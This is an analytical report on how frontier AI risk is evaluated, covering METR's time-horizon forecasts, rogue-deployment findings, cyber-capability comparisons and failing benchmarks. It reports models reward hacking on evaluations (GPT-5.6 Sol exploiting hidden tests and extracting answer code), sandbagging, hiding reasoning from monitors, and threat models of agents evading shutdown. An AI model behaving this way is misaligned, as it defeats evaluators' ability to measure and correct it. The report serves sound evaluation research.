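where p(t) is the chance of success and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which together imply that b is about 0.8. On that curve, the model would have roughly a 16% chance at a 20-hour task.

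A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier work. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

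The numbers are also rough. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* acknowledges that only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the measure depends on very few tasks, whose topics are public, so a developer could train for them even by accident.

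Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether task difficulty for models rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises, so a model's jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Elsewhere the relationship is close to the one METR assumes, which mildly supports a forecast that starts at 2 hours 42 minutes.

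### From a measurement to a judgement of low risk

METR had made a similar argument about GPT-5 in August 2025. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and judged that further "incremental development" was very unlikely to bring the dangers it was looking for. It defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier o3 to GPT-5, without risky changes to the model's design or to what it could access. The definition was partly circular, because evaluators had to know how capable the next model was before they could tell whether the definition covered it. In the later report, METR acknowledged the problem and made a forecast for a fixed six-month period.

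Two threat models define what METR was looking for:

- **AI R&D automation:** AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise set off a rapid "intelligence explosion".
- **Rogue replication:** AI systems can acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, keep them, and avoid being shut down.

METR treats these abilities as precursors and thinks takeover risk is probably low overall if models lack both. The tenfold speedup is METR's own reference point. METR also used a horizon of 20 hours. It said that a model at that level would still fall short of what either threat model requires, not that a model becomes dangerous at that level.

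The evaluators first checked whether the horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes could be a serious underestimate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. They gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own scaffold appeared to do worse than METR's. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14, which they counted as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and doing both, to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

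METR then projected the horizon forward. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown. It also dated the model's ability to 60 days before its release, in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model internally. It took the 97.5th percentile of these projections as a worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. For comparison, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in late September 2025 would reach about 5.4 hours by late April if it doubled every seven months, and about 9 hours if it doubled every four. METR judged that most reasonable projection methods would give a horizon below 20 hours.

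The safety margin is the gap between the projected 13 hours and METR's bound of 20. If the projection rises in proportion to the starting horizon, removing the faulty tasks would raise it to about 17 hours, and counting the cheating as success would raise it to about 19. Doing both would raise it to about 26 hours, past the bound. This doesn't refute METR's conclusion, because METR had good reason to disqualify runs that plainly cheated, and it looked for faulty tasks only among failures, which biases the correction upwards. But the margin was too narrow to make these choices irrelevant.

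In the last step, METR relied on judgement and past experience to connect the 20-hour horizon to the threat models. A model with that horizon would still fail at least half the time on projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, and METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long. Agents had also tended to do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Models that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and in early 2025 METR had found little or no productivity gain among experienced open-source programmers who used AI.

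The tenfold speedup also has an arithmetical limit. If people must spend a fraction r of the original working time checking and correcting the AI's output, the work can go at most 1/r times faster, even if the AI is instantaneous. METR thought that, at least in some areas, detailed review of AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Researchers could therefore not reach a tenfold speedup there until they could leave most of the code unreviewed, and METR did not expect agents to be reliable enough for that. Rogue replication seemed even less likely, since an agent would have to run complex operations while police and fraud teams tried to stop it.

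METR did not assess whether the model's goals were aligned with those of its developer, or the risks from misuse, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from persuasion, or from widespread use in society. It had considered sabotage inside AI companies in its GPT-5 report but mostly left it out this time, because a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. It also said it "cannot rule out significant trend-breaks", for example from a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power. The finding of very low risk therefore applies only to takeover through two routes, by one company's models, over six months of ordinary progress.

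### Five assurances from OpenAI

Even within that scope, METR depended on facts that only OpenAI could know. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR describes the "assurance checklist" it introduced for GPT-5, which asks the developer about matters that could make the results misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent the questions on 5 November and had answers to the most critical ones five days later. It summarised the answers under five assumptions, which it took to be true but had "not independently verified".

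| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR | What fails if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The measured horizon may be too low, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal why |
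| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor | Experience with earlier models no longer shows that METR would notice deliberate underperformance |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically | The 2 hours 42 minutes may reflect METR's tools more than the model, so the forecast starts too low |
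| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight over its security-critical work | The model could corrupt the evidence, or do harm without either precursor ability |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour bound are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | Growth could be faster, or OpenAI's internal lead longer, and the horizon could pass 20 hours |

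METR had some evidence of its own on a few of these points. It read or screened 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was considering deliberate underperformance. But such records are useful only if training has not taught the model to hide its reasoning, so this evidence for the second assumption depends on the first. The monitor used for screening had also caught only 79% of artificial examples of a model reasoning about underperforming in an earlier test.

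The fifth assurance is the hardest for a reader to use, because the information behind it is secret. If OpenAI's internal models were two months further ahead than METR allowed, and horizons doubled every four months, the worst case would grow by a factor of about 1.4, from 13 hours 25 minutes to 19 hours. METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything about this, and later wrote that the confidential information supported the 20-hour bound, but outsiders cannot check that.

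### How conditions weaken a conclusion

METR's finding is a conditional claim, meaning that it holds only if certain assumptions are true. A reader who wants to know how confident to be in the conclusion itself has to combine confidence in the argument with confidence in the assumptions. Let C stand for the conclusion and A for "all the assumptions are true". By the rules of probability,

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not-A) × P(not-A)

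The last term covers the cases in which some assumption is false and the conclusion happens to be true anyway. It can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a minimum:

P(C) ≥ P(C given A) × P(A)

METR gave no probabilities for its assumptions, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of each of the five assumptions, and 95% sure of the conclusion if all five hold. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Multiplying by 0.95 gives a probability of at least about 74% for the conclusion.

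The assumptions may not be independent. If the reader doesn't know how they are related, the worst case is that their failures never overlap. Each has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25%. That leaves a 75% chance that all five hold, and a floor of about 71%. Five answers from the same company to the same questionnaire probably tend to be right or wrong together, which would raise the floor. If they always failed together, the floor would be about 90%.

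| Confidence in each of five assumptions (invented) | Floor if independent | Floor if nothing is known about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 74% | 71% |
| 90% | 56% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 31% | 0% |

A floor of 74% means that, on these numbers, the argument gives no support in up to 26% of cases. The reader needs other reasons to be reassured about those cases, and such reasons may exist, so the floor does not imply a 26% chance that the models are dangerous. If the reader thought the conclusion had an even chance of being true when an assumption failed, its overall probability would be about 85%.

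For a reader who drops METR's condition of ordinary progress, the absence of a trend-break is in effect a sixth assumption. If the reader gave it a 90% chance, also an invented number, the floor would fall to 66% if the assumptions are treated as independent and 62% if they are not. So "very low risk" can be a fair summary of the argument, yet a careful reader can still be much less than certain, even when each assumption looks safe.

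### The forecast against later measurements

The six months covered by METR's forecast ended in May 2026, so the forecast can be compared with what followed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizons in METR's data file as of October.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | about 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | about 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
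| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | about 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

Both OpenAI models came in at less than half of the projected worst case. They did so on the newer set of tasks, which tends to give recent models longer horizons, so the comparison is if anything a little hard on the forecast. (In June, after the period had ended, METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours by its standard method but did not consider the figure robust.)

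This is only modest support for the method. It is easy to stay below a worst-case bound, and a bound of 100 hours would also have held. METR also published no horizon for GPT-5.5. More importantly, the forecast covered models OpenAI might develop, including unreleased ones. According to Metavert, METR later judged that the best internal models at leading companies had probably reached 16 hours or more by February or March 2026. That is above the worst case for April, but the estimate covers several companies and doesn't show that OpenAI's own models had reached 16 hours.

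The forecast would have been wrong by April if it had covered the whole industry, because Mythos Preview passed 13 hours 25 minutes that month. The pace surprised METR's own staff. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

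Models passed the 20-hour mark before the end of the year. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. His article covers METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

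A time horizon above 20 hours does not by itself contradict METR, which had said only that 20 hours was too low for its threat models. The best later evidence on the research speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluators estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This estimate measures the pace of progress, whereas METR's tenfold reference point concerns the speed of researchers, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a twofold change is far short of an intelligence explosion, which fits METR's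 view that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for one.

METR's assumption that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities has also gained some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam made the projections by converting scores from another index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

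### Means, motive and opportunity

METR has since moved from judging single models to companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. The companies had input on which non-public facts the report included.

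METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try), and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). This approach considers the models' goals, which METR had left out in November 2025, and does not require a numerical limit on how capable a model can be.

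METR concluded that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". It added that the agents did not have the means to make these deployments "highly robust", but that it expected their robustness to increase substantially in the coming months.

"Plausibly" is weaker than "probably". METR is claiming that the evidence leaves a credible path to a rogue deployment, without estimating how likely one is or claiming that one has occurred. One reader may take the word to mean 5% and another 50%, without either misreading it. The word is defensible if METR could not justify a number, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because even years without a rogue deployment would not show that one had been implausible in March 2026.

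"Highly robust" limits the claim from the other side. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, published by an advocacy group, explains the phrase as meaning that a deployment could survive a serious investigation, and says the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability for that. There is a wide range between a small deployment that falls apart quickly and one that could survive an investigation. For instance, a group of agents might go unnoticed through several weeks of routine monitoring. METR's headline sentence leaves open whether this was possible.

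The two halves of the sentence also need different amounts of evidence. METR needs one credible route to say that agents plausibly could start something, but it needs confidence that no route existed to say that they lacked the means to make it highly robust. The second claim is an upper bound on what the agents could do, so it is as difficult to support as other claims that a model cannot do something. Yet METR uses "plausibly" only in the first half, and the reassuring second half is hedged only by the "we believe" that covers the whole sentence.

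Small changes in wording can change the finding. In an introduction to a podcast episode, Wiblin wrote that models "now have the means, the motive, and the opportunity" for small rogue deployments at each of the four companies. He left out "plausibly", which turns a possibility that METR could not dismiss into an established fact. The word "now" also extends METR's judgement to whenever someone reads it, although the judgement covered only 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) states the finding even more briefly but keeps "plausibly".

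The finding in May and the November forecast concern different questions, although the month METR examined fell within the six months for which it had called takeover risk from OpenAI's models very low. Rogue replication requires agents to gain resources and defend them against people who want to shut them down, while a small rogue deployment may need only some of the company's own computers and a short time unnoticed. METR had warned in November that its two precursors might not cover every route to a takeover, but a reader who remembered only "very low" would have had no reason to expect the May finding.

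### Are evaluators setting policy?

METR is a private non-profit, and no legislature asked it to decide that a tenfold speedup is the level to worry about. Someone who thinks regulators might already be unable to keep up with a threefold speedup would have chosen a much lower level. Calling a risk "low" is also a value judgement, since a risk that seems low to an engineer may seem unacceptable to people who would bear the harm and get little of the benefit. Critics can fairly say that when journalists and officials repeat such a conclusion, METR's choice starts to serve as a standard even though nobody adopted it as one.

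In the published account, the 20-hour figure appears as a ceiling on METR's own projections, and METR then judged that ceiling to be safe. A bound set this way could hardly have produced an alarming result. METR's judgment would be more persuasive if it had written down, before testing, which horizon would have changed its conclusion, much as the UK's AI Security Institute preregisters its methods.

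METR can reply that no evaluator can judge risk without some point of comparison, and that an unstated one would be worse. Because it published the tenfold figure, a critic who prefers threefold can use the same measurements to argue for a different conclusion. METR also called the risk low without saying that it was acceptable or that OpenAI should release the model. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president similarly described a need for reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems.

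A written threshold can give evaluators something definite to disagree with. Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. A threshold in words has limits, though, because even with extensive access to Anthropic's data, METR could say only that a crossing was plausible.

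The reply is strongest for the tenfold speedup, which any reader can examine and reject. It is weaker for the 20-hour bound, because METR's confidence in that number rests partly on information that OpenAI shared privately. Critics can dispute whether 20 hours is a safe level, but they cannot check this evidence that OpenAI's models would stay below it.

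## Is "no more dangerous than existing models" a sound conclusion?

METR had to choose a 20-hour bound and defend it. An evaluator who claims only that a new model is no more dangerous than existing ones doesn't need such a number. The comparison does need a baseline, but one is always available, such as last year's model or a competitor's product. This is why comparison is the most common substitute for a threshold.

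"No more dangerous" can mean several things. Suppose a developer is about to release model A, and model B is already in use. A score claim is that A does no better than B on the same test of dangerous capabilities, and test scores can support it directly. A marginal-risk claim is that A adds little danger to a world that already has B. That depends on test scores, but also on who can use each model and with what safeguards. An acceptability claim is that A is acceptable because people accepted B, and it depends on whether they had good grounds for doing so.

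Published wording often blurs these meanings. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it wrote that it "did not find any significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models" (OpenAI, 2025). It did not say in that sentence which models it meant, or how large an increase its tests could have detected. METR combined an absolute judgement with a comparison in a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, where it said GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, "especially relative to existing frontier models". METR said this belief came mainly from a general understanding of what frontier models could and couldn't do. It did not think its own tests and OpenAI's results were enough to rule out all large-scale risks, partly because tests before release do not address how a company uses a model internally.

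### Chinese models against American ones

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly compares Chinese models with American ones. In July 2026, it and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published results a week after the model's release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The second is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

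| Measure | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Kimi K3 (Chinese) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that gave full control over what the target runs | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

Shen (2026) reports the 76% average in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the US models were unnamed. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat that comparison exactly.

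The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the strongest recent models. As a claim about scores, this is well supported. If the 41 flaws were independent trials, zero successes would put the 95% upper limit on Kimi K3's success rate at about 7%, far below the US average of 49%. The network attack gives weaker evidence because ten attempts is a small sample. An exact 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and from 26% to 88% for six. Still, Kimi K3 did worse on every measure.

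Kimi K3's lower scores do not show that it posed less risk to the public. The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards off, but people who use the public versions have to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days. An attacker might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3, even though it was the weaker model. The phrase "significantly below" also leaves out the institutes' finding that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access.

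The evidence on Kimi K3 was also narrower than the evidence on its rivals. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only selected tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They gave the estimate a wider error margin, but that does not show whether Kimi K3 is relatively better at other kinds of hacking. AISI did find such a difference in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow hacking tasks but only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on others, so it lagged by about four months or seven, depending on the test.

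CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, combines results from many tests on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). A model that solves half the tasks has odds of one to one, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve about 91%. The scale ranks models but doesn't define a level at which they become dangerous.

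CAISI has since changed its name. Its new mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Critics could reasonably ask whether such a body chooses neutral baselines. The British institute's part in the Kimi K3 work eases some of that worry, and naming the US models would ease it further.

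### A weaker model can add more risk

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a combined measure of hacking ability. Judging by scores alone, more capable models already existed.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged, by contrast, that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

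Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the argument does not depend only on Anthropic's figures. In discussing GLM-5.2, NIST pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. For attackers without access to the best closed models, the relevant baseline is the best model they could already use. CAISI, whose assessment Fasano and colleagues cite, found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. That comparison is a better guide to marginal risk than the gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models.

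### What a fair comparison needs

Even a simple claim about scores can be mistaken when people compare different things. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review traces part of the dispute to the name "Mythos", which covered both an early internal version and a much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first tests were also nearly saturated.

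Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at exploiting flaws.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because no unsaturated public benchmark measured it. Epoch AI looked instead at serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations. The number of flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and with that much extra effort, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

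Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The model may be no better than those tools at finding flaws, or other AI tools that had already searched the code may have left little for any model to find. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in this area probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

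A fair comparison names the exact version of each model and uses tests on which both could still improve. Both models also need the same number of attempts and the same token budget, since more tokens can raise a score considerably. Some tests in Epoch AI's sources count at least one success in eight or sixteen attempts as a pass, while others allow only one attempt. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 20% with one attempt, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen.

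Elicitation is harder to equalise. If a developer has spent months learning how to prompt its own model and then runs a rival's with default settings, part of the difference in results will come from the extra effort. Identical tools can also be unfair if they suit one model better. An evaluator can report each model's result under a common setup, the best result found for it, and the time spent on it. To compare capability, evaluators should turn safeguards off for both models. To compare risk to the public, they should test each model with the safeguards its users will face, or with none if users can remove them.

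### How Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, relies heavily on comparisons with the company's other models. For biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, a model it had already assessed. This can be a sensible way to save effort, but only if Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5, which the automated tests did not settle.

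| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall capability index (95% interval) | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Working exploits with full control on ExploitBench | 99 | 132 |
| Designs delivered in a protein project, out of 30 | 17 and 0 in two runs | 30 in one run |

Opus 5 also did slightly better at designing RNA sequences without help. When both models could study earlier graded attempts, it did slightly worse on all but one measure.

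The protein project was important to Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered every design. An early version of Opus 5 abandoned part of the goal in one run and delivered nothing in the other, because it repeatedly got stuck checking its own work.

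That weakness is relevant because developing a new weapon would require long, open-ended work. But three runs are very few, and better prompts or a later version might have broken the checking loop. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale. It also kept biological safeguards at the level used for the earlier Opus 4.8, so its decision did not depend on the comparison alone.

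The hacking results sound different depending on the baseline. Opus 5 produced a quarter fewer complete exploits than Mythos 5, Anthropic's best model, but about 50 times as many as the previous Opus, Opus 4.8, which produced only two. A developer could accurately report either comparison alone, but Anthropic reported both.

A comparison with Mythos 5 could not by itself show what the public release of Opus 5 would add, because Anthropic's most capable generally available model was Claude Fable 5. For hacking, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that all Opus 5 users could search source code for flaws. This comparison of safeguards is more useful evidence about marginal risk than the difference in scores.

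### When the baseline itself is in doubt

Showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an existing one supports calling it acceptable only if the existing model was acceptable. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, meaning the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as very low. It found no new cause for concern in Opus 5 and therefore rated the risk very low again. Three weeks later, Anthropic published a wider Risk Report covering the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change shows how quickly a rating based on an earlier assessment can go out of date, though the new rating covered more than Opus 5 and doesn't show that Opus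 5 was worse than Fable 5.

Anthropic also disclosed that its biological-weapons filters were off for a large set of contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company then retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Any earlier comparison that assumed the filters worked everywhere would have had the same error in its baseline.

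Outside reviewers can also find that a developer has not shown its baseline to be safe. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still have been low, but a later developer could not use "similar to Opus 4.6" as proof of low risk without first providing the missing support.

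Errors shared by all models can leave their ranking correct but make a conclusion about safety wrong. Suppose that danger begins at 30 points and that a test detects only half of each model's ability. Models A and B both score 20, though their true scores are 40. The evaluator correctly finds them equal but wrongly concludes that both are below the danger level.

Small increases in risk also compound. Suppose each new release is 10% riskier than the last, and evaluators call each increase small enough to accept. After ten releases, the risk has grown by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). This can happen even if every comparison is accurate, and it can go unnoticed if the tests are too imprecise to detect a 10% change.

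Anthropic's capability index shows how easily this could happen. Opus 5 scored 0.8 points above Mythos 5, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Ten real gains of that size would add up to 8 points, more than the distance from Opus 5's score to the top of its interval. Evaluators can guard against this drift by comparing each model with a fixed early baseline as well as with its predecessor. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline, since it measures a model's help against the tools of 2021.

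### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is often the right thing for a company to estimate when deciding whether to release a model, because the company can change only the risk its own decision adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may prevent little harm, and it would also deny the model to people who could use it for good. Fasano and colleagues note that the hacking skills they worry about can also help defenders secure their systems. OpenAI follows this reasoning in its policy of considering the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival has already released something similar.

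Marginal risk also has a practical advantage, because evaluators can measure some of it directly, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial with novices. Evaluators call the help a model adds to existing tools "uplift". The renamed US centre has drafted guidance on measuring it, and NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

This reasoning works less well for a government, which can act on the whole industry. Suppose five companies offer models that would each give an attacker the same help. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero. If all five withdrew their models, the help would disappear, so the five marginal risks don't add up to the risk the models create together.

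When a report gives both absolute and marginal risk, a company can argue that withholding its model would achieve little, while officials can still see that the total danger may call for action across the industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic's August report for covering both kinds of risk.

The EU's Code of Practice lets a company skip independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would foreseeably increase the risk. Opus 5 would be a borderline case if Mythos 5 were the reference for biology, because Opus 5 scored slightly higher on several tests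 and Anthropic's main evidence that it was weaker came from a handful of runs.

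## What can an evaluator say when the test itself fails?

A comparison between two models is only as reliable as their scores, and by mid-2026 some well-known tests no longer gave usable scores for the strongest models. Tests fail in different ways, so an evaluator has to know how a test failed before deciding what its result still supports.

| Failure | What happens | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
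| Saturation | The model solves nearly every task | The score no longer limits how capable the model could be |
| Cheating, or reward hacking | The model earns credit through a flaw in the task or the scoring | The score may be too high, or too low if testers fail the model on tasks it could have done honestly |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the test | Good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use |
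| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | The capability score is too low |

OpenAI lists three further hazards. Refusals and broken tasks, such as those with missing files, make a model look weaker than it is. Contamination makes it look stronger, because the model has already seen the answers or can look them up.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described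 the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What must be true for this to be the model's honest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | It could not have done those tasks honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | It would have done as well on them as on similar tasks it attempted honestly |
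| Success | over 270 hours | not given | It could have done all of them honestly |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It honestly solves three, honestly fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if testers drop the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Had it worked honestly on those five, it might have solved none, some or all of them, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. A model may cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for it to solve honestly, in which case dropping those runs makes its success rate look too high.

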